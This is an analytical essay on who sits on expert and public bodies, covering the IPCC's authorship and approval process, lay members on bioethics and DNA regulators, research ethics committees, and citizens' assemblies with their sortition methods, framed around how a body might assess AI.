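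The way the IPCC pursued regional balance may have contributed to the glacier error. The InterAcademy Council found that few lead authors of regional chapters came from outside the region they assessed, and that five of seven regional chapters had at most one outside contributing author. Some of the leading experts on a region live elsewhere, so selecting authors this way makes a chapter team narrower, even if it makes the whole organisation broader. But in its case study of the error, the council blamed the authors, the review editors and the poor evaluation of sources, not the choice of authors.

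Breadth also adds work. Reviewers sent about 1,550 comments on the Asia chapter and 90,000 on the whole assessment. Widening the pool of reviewers makes it more likely that somebody will spot an error, but leaves the authors less time to consider each comment.

The IPCC had lacked formal criteria for choosing authors, and the council recommended that it adopt them. The council also recommended more outside experts on regional chapters and a stronger role for review editors, who would pick out the most important comments. The IPCC (2011) adopted revised procedures at a meeting in Kampala. Its rules now include the selection criteria listed above and a procedure for correcting errors. Working groups must also cross-check material that overlaps with another group's, and the rules generally exclude newspapers and magazines as scientific sources.

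The council pointed out that the review was not truly independent, because the people who prepared a report also chose its review editors. Under the 2013 rules, the working group's bureau still chooses them, and one editor per chapter normally belongs to the bureau. A body that assesses AI could avoid this weakness by having someone outside the writing process appoint the people who check the work.

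### Being on the team and being heard

An author can be on a team and have little effect on the chapter. An author from a developed country and one from a developing country usually lead a chapter together, but the interviews in *The Order of Scientific Assessment* indicate that the developed-country author leads in practice. That author is more likely to have a research assistant, easy access to journals and fluent English. When meetings moved online during the COVID-19 pandemic, poor internet connections cut some developing-country authors off altogether. Contributing authors are often colleagues of the lead authors, and 90% of contributing authors in the first four assessments came from industrialised countries.

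Authors disagree about the reasons. A coordinating lead author on the fourth assessment complained that half the lead authors on the chapter were not competent, and blamed "politically correct appointments". One lead author from a developing country said colleagues had been welcoming but the developing-country members were out of their depth. An African woman in a 2018 survey said she was as qualified as the others, confident and fluent in English, "but I was never listened to". These individual comments cannot show whether lack of expertise or being ignored is more common. Either problem makes the discussion that produces a chapter less diverse than its list of authors. Better nominations would help with lack of expertise, and better chairing would help qualified members be heard.

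In *Adverse Climate*, authors from the sixth assessment describe similar barriers, especially in Working Group II. They report that the process marginalised authors from the global south, women, early-career scientists, non-native English speakers and people from outside academia. Caretta and Maharaj (2024), in *Diversity in IPCC author’s composition does not equate to inclusion*, also draw on their own experience of that assessment. Although personal accounts like these are good evidence that exclusion happens, they don't reliably show how often it happens.

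*Adverse Climate* also criticises "physics-first objectivity", under which other forms of knowledge count only once Western scientific methods have verified them. This argument is harder to accept in full, because an assessment needs some shared way of checking factual claims, whoever makes them. But authors can only check claims they have heard, so a team that ignores local knowledge from the start will never find out whether it was right. The InterAcademy Council thought indigenous knowledge could help judge ways of adapting to climate change.

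Even authors who are heard may add less variety than their nationality suggests. Standring cites research on Working Group III by Corbera and colleagues, who found that authors nominally from the global south were often products of academic and professional networks in the global north. People with similar training are more likely to make the same errors. These authors may still know more about conditions in their own countries, so the loss of variety is probably greatest on questions of theory and method.

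Some organisers defend appointing less established scientists on the grounds that membership introduces them to international networks, which helps them publish and makes them stronger candidates later. This is reasonable for a body whose reports are several years apart. But a panel that has to judge an AI model next month would depend on these scientists long before they had developed in this way.

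The IPCC has responded with training in inclusive practice, which began for the current assessment in December 2025. An IPCC expert meeting also recommended monitoring that goes beyond counting participants.

### Which disciplines carry weight

Disciplinary balance is harder to measure than balance by region or gender. Working Group I is still the most uniform by discipline. According to *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, its members' shared training lets them get to the substance quickly but gives people with high standing in the field more influence over the discussion. Working Group II has to spend time on terms that mean different things in different disciplines. Research on the fifth assessment found that economists dominated Working Group III. Critics have long asked for more sociologists, human geographers and other social scientists.

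In the IPCC's second assessment, Working Group III estimated the social costs of climate change using a value of $1.5 million for a life in the rich countries of the OECD and $150,000 for a life in a developing country. Economists often base such values on what people can pay to reduce a risk, which gives poorer people's lives a lower value. Using those values to judge worldwide damage is an ethical choice. Developing-country governments objected, and the report stalled at the approval stage. Authors from other disciplines might have raised the problem sooner, though better oversight of how the economists answered review comments could also have prevented the dispute.

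Experts from different disciplines also express uncertainty differently. In the fourth assessment, Working Group I mostly gave the probability of an outcome, Working Group II mostly gave its confidence that a statement was correct, and Working Group III described only the amount of evidence and the level of agreement among experts. The InterAcademy Council found that Working Group II had attached "high confidence" to some statements too vague to refute. A panel of microbiologists, security analysts and machine-learning researchers would have the same difficulty unless it first agreed on what "high risk" meant.

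### Why governments accept the reports, and at what cost

Governments "accept" the full IPCC report as a balanced assessment without negotiating its wording. They "approve" its Summary for Policymakers line by line, in a session open to all 195 member governments.

Governments agree the outline, nominate authors, comment on drafts and settle the wording of the summary, so they would find it awkward to reject the findings afterwards. No single government picks the authors, whereas the US energy secretary picked them for the American Climate Working Group in 2025. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, said that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had not taken part. Standring likewise says the reports are accepted partly because people believe they represent views from the global south.

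The IPCC has both a diverse group of authors and a government veto over the summary, so its record cannot show how much each contributes to the panel's acceptance. A new body with similarly diverse authors but no government veto might get much less cooperation than the IPCC does.

Respondents to the InterAcademy Council's questionnaire raised more concerns about line-by-line approval than about any other part of the process. Sessions last several days and often end with an all-night meeting, which favours people with stamina and countries with large delegations. Shortening a huge report necessarily removes caveats, and politics can affect which ones are cut. A Dutch government agency found that, with governments' agreement, Working Group II's summary in the fourth assessment focused more on negative impacts than the full report did. Authors may also have to contradict their own government's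 delegates, who are sometimes their employers.

Lead authors can reject summary wording that conflicts with the underlying report, and governments with opposing interests may cancel out each other's influence. But the approved summary can also change the chapters, because the IPCC lets authors amend an accepted chapter to make it consistent with the summary, provided they list the changes in writing. After the second assessment, a critic accused lead authors of corrupting peer review by altering a chapter that governments had already accepted. The rules at the time neither allowed nor prohibited this, and the IPCC tightened them in 1999.

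The council proposed that governments submit written comments before the session, and suggested approving summaries section by section as a possible alternative to line-by-line approval. The IPCC introduced a round of written comments but still approves summaries line by line.

The process is slow. The seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023, and the IPCC appointed the authors two years later. It then expected the working group reports to start appearing in mid-2028 and the final synthesis by late 2029. A similar body could give governments a shared account of the evidence on AI, but it would need a much faster way to publish technical findings, without waiting for governments to agree on every line.

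## Reserving seats for lay members: bioethics commissions and regulators

The IPCC assesses evidence and leaves governments to decide how to respond. Several bodies in medicine and biology decide, or come close to deciding, what doctors and researchers may do. Lawmakers have been reluctant to give that power to the doctors and researchers, so they have reserved seats for other people. Typically, a statute caps the number of specialists or guarantees seats for non-specialists, while staff and outside reviewers supply the science and the mixed body decides.

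### Who counts as lay

The exact wording of these rules matters. The U.S. Congress' *National Research Act* (1974) created an eleven-member commission to study the ethics of research on human beings. "Five (and not more than five)" members had to be people who had done such research, so researchers could never outvote the rest. But the cap did not cover doctors who did no research, and every member had to be "distinguished" in a field such as medicine, law, theology or public affairs, which left people without professional standing little chance of a seat.

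Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. *Schedule 1 The Authority*, part of the 1990 Act that created the HFEA, bars current and former doctors from being chair or deputy chair, along with anyone who has worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body or helped to commission or fund research that uses them. People in these categories must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members. On a board of fourteen, that means four or five specialists and nine or ten lay members.

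*Schedule 2 The human tissue authority* sets a different test for a sister body, the Human Tissue Authority, requiring that at least half its members have never had a professional interest in the activities it regulates. A retired psychiatrist could therefore count as lay there but as a specialist at the HFEA.

| Body | Membership rule | Who appoints |
|---|---|---|
| US National Commission (1974) | Five researchers out of eleven | Health secretary |
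| US President's Commission, its successor | Three researchers, three people from health care, five from other fields | President |
| US Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (from December 1978) | At least six of 25 voting members with knowledge of law, professional conduct, public attitudes, the environment or similar | Health secretary |
| HFEA | Lay chair and deputy; specialists at least a third but fewer than half of the rest | Health secretary |
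| Human Tissue Authority | At least half with no professional interest in the field | Mostly the health secretary |

The successor commission's rule, which the U.S. Code (2008) preserves, gave medicine and medical research six of the eleven seats. Congress kept the mixture of fields but no longer guaranteed outsiders a majority.

These quotas limit a profession's power, but not the power of whoever makes the appointments. The health secretary chooses every member of the HFEA, and in 2004 the White House dropped two members of a later bioethics council. Quotas don't deal with personal conflicts of interest either. Under a separate rule in the 1990 Act, a member with an interest in a licence must declare it and normally has to withdraw, and the decision is void if they take part anyway.

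### The National Commission and the Belmont Report

Congress created the National Commission after newspapers exposed abuses of research subjects, most notoriously in the Tuskegee syphilis study, as Today in Civil Liberties History's *National Research Act Protects Human Research Subjects* recounts. Five of its eleven members were researchers. The others were three lawyers, two ethicists and Dorothy Height, president of the National Council of Negro Women.

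Their main task was to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on people. The Belmont Report, dated September 1978, named three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. It used these to derive requirements for informed consent, weighing risks against benefits, and choosing subjects fairly. American regulations on human research are still based on the report.

The report is good evidence that a mixed body can produce lasting principles, but weak evidence about technical competence, because the question was hardly technical. The commission's work on psychosurgery, meaning brain surgery to change behaviour or emotions, is a better test. Congress told it to evaluate the need for such operations and decide whether they were ever appropriate. The commission paid outside researchers to examine patients, and the researchers found that many had improved. It then recommended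 allowing the surgery under strict safeguards. The chairman, Kenneth Ryan, admitted that he had expected to oppose it. In this case the members had to commission the science and be willing to change their minds, but they did not have to know the science in advance.

The commission could only make recommendations, but the Act required the health secretary to respond to them. The secretary had 60 days to publish each one for comment and a further 180 days to decide whether to act on it, and had to publish reasons for any refusal. The Act went further on fetal research, banning the department from funding most research on living fetuses until the commission had made its recommendations, which were due within four months.

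### Cambridge judges the biologists

In the mid-1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists work through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

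Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and set up a review board.

The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had wanted supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens, but Sullivan thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others had wanted a panel of biologists, but the dispute was among biologists, and he doubted he could find any without preconceived views. He also saw a problem in letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest. He therefore picked residents with different backgrounds.

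The panel's members included a former mayor, a structural engineer, a hospital board's secretary, a public health nurse and an academic who worked on urban and environmental policy, according to Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* says that none of the members had known anything about recombinant DNA. But two were former city councillors and two were doctors, one of them a specialist in infectious diseases, so the panel was not a cross-section of the city.

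The board could hire scientific consultants, with the city manager's approval, and ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT. It heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 it recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The most important was that P3 experiments should use weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory. The board's chairman by then, former mayor Daniel Hayes, said this precaution came from a University of Michigan study and would add safety "at not much trouble to the researcher". The city's rules also required safety training and put laboratory technicians on the universities' biohazard committees, according to the National Library of Medicine.

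*DNA, Eventually*, Dalton's report for Harvard's student newspaper, describes the reaction. George Wald, a biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported it, was also impressed, though he thought the rules for P3 were strict enough for P4. Wald's praise is more telling because the decision went against him. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, was less satisfied and tried to extend the ban by 90 days. The council agreed to 30 days and adopted the board's proposals in February.

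According to The Economist's *One city's concern*, the board concluded that neither the risks nor the benefits were properly known. That was a fair summary of the evidence. A few months later, in June 1977, a scientific workshop agreed that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In hindsight, the extra precautions were probably unnecessary, as were many of the precautions in the NIH guidelines, which specialists had written.

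### Widening the national committee

The specialists were the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which drafted the NIH guidelines. It began with fourteen members, all scientists. In 1976 it asked for lay members and gained two, a professor of government and a bioethicist.

The panel was too narrow even as a scientific body. Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH's director, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. He blames a shortage of other disciplines, especially experts on infection, who better understood how unlikely the laboratory strain was to cause an epidemic. The molecular biologists knew how to move the genes, but the main question was whether the resulting bacteria could spread. Cambridge's lay board happened to include an infectious-disease doctor.

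In December 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged the committee to 25 voting members. At least six had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes, the environment or occupational health. Califano also took over from Fredrickson the power to appoint members, and federal agencies received non-voting seats. Several scientists protested, including Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 Asilomar conference at which biologists agreed on the first safety principles. According to the National Library of Medicine, they feared that lay members would not understand the science.

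The rules became looser after the newcomers joined, contrary to any expectation that they would block research. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes three changes. In January 1980, the NIH relaxed containment for many experiments with the standard strain, which about 80% of all studies used. It relaxed the rules again that November. In July 1981, after a vote by the RAC, it exempted research with the strain altogether.

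The RAC did not approve every proposal to relax the guidelines. In 1981 two scientists, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, proposed turning them into a voluntary code, but the committee eventually voted 17–3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The lay members could not have supplied 17 votes alone, so many of the scientists must have agreed.

This before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of lay members. The old committee had drafted the December 1978 guidelines, which had already lowered containment, and new experiments were showing that the risks were smaller than feared. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the RAC, notes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that other industrialised countries relaxed their rules at about the same time. The evidence still counts against the prediction that lay members would keep the rules strict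 regardless of the facts. Whether a committee of scientists would have moved faster is unknown.

The oversight caused some delay. Fredrickson describes a "modest additional burden of procedural safeguards", and by early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the first scientists to urge caution, was complaining that the rules were being relaxed too slowly. Walters puts the combined delay from Asilomar and the RAC at two or three years at most, and attributes much of it to the lack of a procedure for revising the original guidelines. A body that oversees a fast-moving field probably needs such a procedure more than it needs any particular mix of members.

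Widening the RAC's membership may have helped most with acceptance. Walters says that people came to see the new RAC as broadly representative of public opinion, and Congress, which had considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, passed none of them. But Walters sat on the committee he is judging. Congress was also losing interest before the new members arrived, and scientists had lobbied hard against the bills.

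### The HFEA and mitochondrial donation

Lay people had a minority of the votes on the RAC, but they have a majority on the HFEA. In *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism*, Montgomery called the HFEA's licensing system the first comprehensive attempt in English law to make medical science democratically accountable. The HFEA's best-documented hard case is mitochondrial donation.

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, embryologists move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria to her children. British law prohibited the treatment but let Parliament permit it through regulations.

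The decision took several years, and different people handled different parts of it.

| Question | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe, and does it work? | A scientific panel convened by the HFEA (2011, 2013, 2014 and 2016) | No evidence that it is unsafe, but more experiments needed; by 2016, ready for cautious use |
| Is it ethical? | The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body (2012) | Yes, if it proves acceptably safe and effective |
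| What does the public think? | Participants in workshops, a survey and an open consultation run for the HFEA (2012) | General support, if it is safe enough and regulated |
| How should ministers proceed? | The HFEA's lay-majority board (2013) | If they permit it, license the clinics and follow up the children |
| Should the law allow it? | Parliament (2015) | Yes, by 382 votes to 128 in the Commons and 280 to 48 in the Lords |
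| May this clinic treat this patient? | The HFEA and its committees (from 2017) | A licence for a clinic in Newcastle, then approval patient by patient |

In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that seven women had given birth to eight babies. In the babies' blood, the share of mitochondrial DNA with the mother's mutation ranged from undetectable to 16%, well below the level that normally causes disease. The results are encouraging, but the children are too few and too young to establish the long-term risks.

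The procedure kept most of the factual work with scientists and left the decision to change the law with elected politicians, but the separation was not complete. In 2016 the scientific panel recommended cautious use where a child would otherwise be likely to inherit a serious disease and the parents had no acceptable alternative. This recommendation combined a finding about safety with a view on how much risk was worth taking. The HFEA's board then had to decide whether to accept the recommendation, and it agreed with the panel.

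The evidence of "general support" among the public was also mixed. The workshops and the survey were favourable, but most people who answered the open questionnaire were opposed. People who volunteer an opinion on a controversial treatment often have strong views, so the HFEA had reason to give the questionnaire less weight as a measure of public opinion. But an authority that wanted the opposite result could have cited the questionnaire instead.

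It is hard to say what the lay majority contributed. The board followed its scientific advisers, so a board of doctors might well have reached the same conclusion, and Britain has no fertility regulator run by doctors to compare it with. In the United States, by contrast, Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration in December 2015 from considering applications for the treatment. But the two countries' politics differ so much, especially over embryos, that we can learn very little about committee membership from comparing them.

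A lay quota for the HFEA's board does not guarantee lay influence over a particular licence. The authority's *Standing orders* (2026) delegate licensing functions and set out separate procedures for a Licence Committee and an Executive Licensing Panel, which is made up of staff. This saves time, because the full board can concentrate on policy while smaller groups deal with routine cases.

### What lay members do on research ethics committees

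National commissions are rare, so it's hard to study them systematically. Research ethics committees, which review proposed studies on human beings, are far more common. In the United States they are called institutional review boards, and the 1974 Act required them at institutions that applied for federal health research grants. American boards must include someone who is not a scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution, though one person can fill both roles.

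In *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) recorded 17 meetings at large medical research centres and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. The boards assign each proposal to a few designated reviewers. Community members were seldom the main reviewer and felt hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than their colleagues. But when they were not designated reviewers, they participated markedly more than other members, mostly by discussing what the consent form told participants. When they reviewed a proposal, they were more likely than others to raise confidentiality.

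So these members did speak up, but about a narrow range of subjects. A British paper, *Lay REC members* (2013), describes similar work: checking that written materials are readable, that researchers have thought about participants' practical needs, and that there will be a plain-language summary. These checks are useful because a patient who cannot understand a consent form has not really consented, and a specialist who has read hundreds of them may no longer notice the jargon. But members who make these checks are not challenging a trial's design or its estimate of the risk.

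Whether lay members feel able to make such a challenge seems to depend on the board. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reviews contrasting results. The 28 non-scientists on the NIH's own fourteen boards said they contributed actively and that others listened to them. Studies at academic health centres found members who felt ill prepared and not respected. These studies report how members felt, and a member can feel respected without changing decisions.

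Preparation is one likely reason for the difference. *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect*, a trade publication article, describes a study by the researcher Sengupta in which only seven members, or 22%, had received any formal orientation. For some of the seven, this was an hour's conversation with the chair and the administrator. Experience can help too. One British lay member told Healthtalk, a collection of personal accounts, that she had felt the need to prove to the clinicians and researchers that she could do more than comment on information sheets. About two years later she was chairing the committee.

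### Is the role too vague?

Critics argue that nobody has decided what lay members are for. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* finds a lack of clarity about what they should contribute and why it matters. Committees do not recruit them systematically, and some members have close links to the university whose research they review or are retired doctors and scientists. Butcher (2020), for example, describes in *Community Member's Perspective* joining another board as a community member representing the public after more than 50 years as a research scientist, including 25 on review boards representing scientists.

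Butcher may well be an excellent member, and better than most at spotting a flawed study. But a board that fills its lay seat this way gets another scientist instead of someone who would ask what a word meant, which was the supposed reason for having the seat.

Some organisations have defined the role of lay members. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* summarises guidance from the World Health Organization, which defines a lay person as someone with no professional training in biomedicine or clinical research and no affiliation with a research institution. Under this guidance, lay members should represent the interests of potential participants and help judge whether information is clear, consent is voluntary and rights are protected. There should also be enough of them to influence the decision. By this standard, Butcher would not qualify, and one lay member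 among a dozen scientists would probably not be enough.

This answers the charge of vagueness, but the usual justifications for lay members call for different people, which is a harder problem. If the purpose is independence from the institution, a scientist from another city would qualify. If it is to catch incomprehensible writing, the member should be unfamiliar with the subject, and will gradually get worse at the job as they learn more about it. If it is to represent the community, one or two people can't do it, however they are chosen. Lidz and colleagues concluded that the members they observed offered a non-scientific view more than they represented anybody.

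Lay members might also judge risk differently. The scoping review on membership cites a study in which healthy people rated typical research risks higher than they would be rated under federal regulations. The review treats this as a sign that non-scientists have something valuable to add. That depends on why the ratings differed. If the participants overestimated the chance of injury, a briefing should change their minds. If they knew the odds and still objected, they were expressing a view about acceptable risk, on which the regulators have no special expertise.

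Little research tests whether any of this protects participants better. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found that 104 of the papers it covered, just over half, assessed committees' structures and protocols, while only 50 looked at the outcome of a review. The Kyrgyz committee had no lay members, and according to the study of its letters, this weakened its ability to resist institutional bias. But letters from a single committee cannot show how they would have differed with lay members present. A fairer test would send the same proposals, some with known flaws, to committees with and without lay members and compare the flaws each group found.

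A recent scheme for medical AI avoids some of the vagueness by giving lay people a specific task. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* describes a panel of 14 patients who help assess AI tools at Stanford's hospitals. They receive basic training in AI, then meet monthly to discuss simple explanations of each tool and questions about what patients value. Ethicists combine their comments with those of clinicians and developers and make recommendations to the hospital's leaders. After a year, the organisers said that patients had pointed out problems in how clinics would use the tools, without delaying the assessments. The organisers were judging their own scheme, and the patients advise rather than vote. But the panel asked patients about their experience of those clinics, which the developers did not have.

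## Drawing citizens by lot and briefing them: citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly has a few dozen or more lay members, compared with one or two on an ethics committee. The members are drawn by lottery, study a question for several days and then recommend what to do. Organisers also call these groups citizens' juries, citizens' panels or civic assemblies. These assemblies usually advise a government and rarely decide anything themselves.

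### From 6,000 letters to fifteen recommendations

*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how an Australian jury on AI in health care followed the usual steps. In February 2023 the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits assemblies, posted invitations to 6,000 randomly selected households. Only 109 eligible people volunteered, a response rate of 1.8%. The foundation drew 31 of them by lottery so that the group roughly matched the population by gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. People who worked on AI or in clinical jobs were excluded. Two people withdrew and one replacement joined, so 30 people served, and each was paid $1,015.

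The jury had to say when, if ever, Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The jurors worked online for fifteen days, reading a booklet, watching four short videos by experts, learning about cognitive biases and sending the experts questions. After ten days they listed what they still did not know, and the researchers looked for answers. They then met in Sydney for three days. The organisers often reshuffled the small discussion groups at random so jurors heard from different people. Groups of four to seven drafted the recommendations, and the whole jury commented, redrafted and voted. A recommendation needed 24 supporters to pass. Fifteen passed, thirteen of them unanimously.

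### How the lottery works

Some groups, especially graduates, accept invitations more often than others. Organisers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and the lottery must meet all of them at once. This gives people from groups with few volunteers a better chance of selection than the rest. Older selection software filled the seats one at a time and left some volunteers with almost no chance. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEXIMIN, an algorithm that makes the smallest individual chance as large as the quotas allow, then the second smallest, and so on.

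Suppose seven people volunteer for a panel of two. The panel must have one younger and one older person, and also one graduate and one non-graduate. Three of the volunteers are young graduates, two are older non-graduates, one is a young non-graduate and one is an older graduate. Six valid panels pair a young graduate with an older non-graduate, and the seventh pairs the young non-graduate with the older graduate. If the organisers drew one of these seven panels with equal probability, the two people in the seventh would each have a one-in-seven chance of selection. LEXIMIN instead gives their panel a 25% chance and divides the other 75% equally among the remaining six.

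| Volunteers | Chance each, if all valid panels are equally likely | Chance each under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|
| Three young graduates | 29% | 25% |
| Two older non-graduates | 43% | 37.5% |
| One young non-graduate | 14% | 25% |
| One older graduate | 14% | 25% |

No lottery could do better for the worst-off volunteers, because raising any of the 25% figures would push another one below 25%.

A real assembly has too many valid panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few, works out the fairest lottery over those, and searches for another panel that would make the lottery fairer. When no such panel exists, the lottery is the fairest possible, and a random draw from it picks the assembly. In one case, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, so an equal chance for each would have been 6.4%. The older software gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone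 at least 2.6%.

LEXIMIN also has weaknesses. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that volunteers can guarantee themselves a place by lying about their traits. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out in *Maximally Random Sortition* that LEXIMIN also spreads its lottery over only a few of the possible panels. Their alternative makes every valid panel equally likely, as in the middle column of the table, but makes volunteers' chances of selection somewhat less equal. They tested it on real cases by deleting one set of quotas, such as those for age, and checking whether the resulting panels still met them. Their panels did so more often than LEXIMIN-style ones. This is an advantage because organisers cannot set a quota for everything that matters.

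### What quotas miss

Both methods are fair only to the people who volunteered. According to Flanigan and colleagues, typically 2–5% of those invited volunteer, and these volunteers may differ from everyone else in ways that no quota covers.

Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people, half of them graduates, and 40% of both graduates and non-graduates are worried about AI. Graduates are twice as likely to volunteer as non-graduates, and worried people are three times as likely as unworried ones. The assembly has 40 places, with a quota of 20 graduates and 20 non-graduates.

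| Group | Invited | Volunteers | Average places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates, worried | 2,000 | 120 | 13.3 |
| Graduates, not worried | 3,000 | 60 | 6.7 |
| Non-graduates, worried | 2,000 | 60 | 13.3 |
| Non-graduates, not worried | 3,000 | 30 | 6.7 |

The quota fully corrects the surplus of graduates but not the surplus of people worried about AI. About 27 of the 40 members are worried, compared with 16 in a true cross-section, so a minority view in the population starts out as the view of a large majority in the assembly. A bigger assembly would have the same proportions. A quota for worry would fix this if the organisers asked volunteers about it beforehand, but they would still miss differences in trust, free time or anything else they had not asked about.

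Data from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, show some of this happening. For its assembly in November 2025, described in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), it sent 7,000 letters with a questionnaire. It got 734 replies and 177 volunteers, and chose 40 people. Graduates made up 44% of those who replied, 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the final group. People on the political right made up 11%, 7% and 8% of the same groups. The organisers had set targets for education and political position, which partly corrected the imbalance. They set none for attitudes to AI, although the questionnaire asked about them. They also suspected that the technical subject had discouraged people who knew little about AI from replying.

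### Learning, and who does the teaching

Members learn, and many change their minds. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) studied about 300 randomly selected people in Britain who spent a weekend in 1994 discussing crime. Participants answered more factual questions correctly afterwards, and the share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. In this format, called Deliberative Polling, organisers survey participants before and after the discussion but do not ask them to agree on recommendations.

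People's views may also shift because of events in the news, so newer polls add a control group that does not take part. For an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. A control group isolates the effect of the whole event, but it cannot separate the discussion's effect from the speakers' effect.

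Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) followed a twelve-person citizens' jury considering the future of a road through the Queensland rainforest. The jurors' views changed more while they were taking in information than while they were discussing it. This was one small jury, but if it was typical, whoever chooses the briefing material has more influence than any member.

This could have mattered in the Swiss assembly. EPFL's AI centre organised and partly funded it, and Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, gave the introductory lecture, which covered Swiss AI initiatives among other topics. By the end, members viewed AI more favourably on average, and one of their proposals was for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL named as a possible recipient. The lecture may not have caused this. In the earlier survey, 57% of respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly,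 compared with 10% for technology companies. Members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but they could not know what other speakers would have told them.

Members sometimes notice what their briefings leave out. In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State held an assembly on its own use of AI. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), several members asked why no county employees were speaking. The county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so the members wrote rules for people they had not been able to question. One member complained that the facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations on the subject, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix.

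There are partial safeguards. In Australia, each of the four experts reviewed the others' talks in draft. Outside organisations checked the briefing for a November 2025 forum on AI agents, which had Meta, Microsoft and four other companies as partners. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, were cautious about using agents for medical and financial tasks but became open to it with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. This may well be a considered view, but it also suits companies that sell agents, and a briefing written by their critics might have led participants to a different one. Organisers could test this by running two assemblies on the same question with different speakers.

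### What governments do with the results

France's citizens' convention on climate is the best-known test of whether a government will act on an assembly's advice. Its 150 members had to find socially just ways of cutting the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. They produced 149 proposals, which lawyers helped turn into legal text. President Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter", but rejected some of them, including a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h and a tax on dividends.

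Estimates of how many proposals the government adopted vary widely. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay that advocates government by lottery, says that more than 60% are now policy. In 2021, the French environmental news site Reporterre put the figure at 10%. The government may have adopted some measures later, but much of the gap probably depends on whether weakened versions count as adopted. The assembly's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

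Adoption is a poor measure of quality, because a government can adopt the easy proposals and drop the useful ones. Comparing assemblies' proposals with governments' own plans is more informative. Lage and colleagues (2023) examined 860 recommendations from climate assemblies in ten European countries and the EU. Of these, 39% involved reducing demand, for example by travelling less, rather than relying only on cleaner technology. That was three to six times the share in governments' national energy and climate plans, and assembly members passed these measures with 93% approval on average.

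So assemblies do more than repeat what officials were already planning. One reading is that citizens with no election to fight will support effective measures that ministers avoid. Another is that citizens support these measures because they will not have to enforce them or answer for the cost. Lage and colleagues compared the kinds of policy chosen but did not measure whether the citizens' versions would cut emissions further.

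The 93% figure also needs careful interpretation, because *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) notes that high rates of agreement are typical of assemblies. Agreement is high partly because members discuss the proposals, and partly because groups that need 80% support tend to reword a proposal until few people object.

### Assemblies on AI

Four assemblies have made recommendations about AI since 2023. The smallest was the People's Panel on AI. It followed the UK's AI Safety Summit and its fringe events for a week (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). The newest is in Snohomish County. KNKX reports that it has 29 members, but New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the number as 40.

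| Assembly | Question | Main recommendations on values and institutions | Main technical recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
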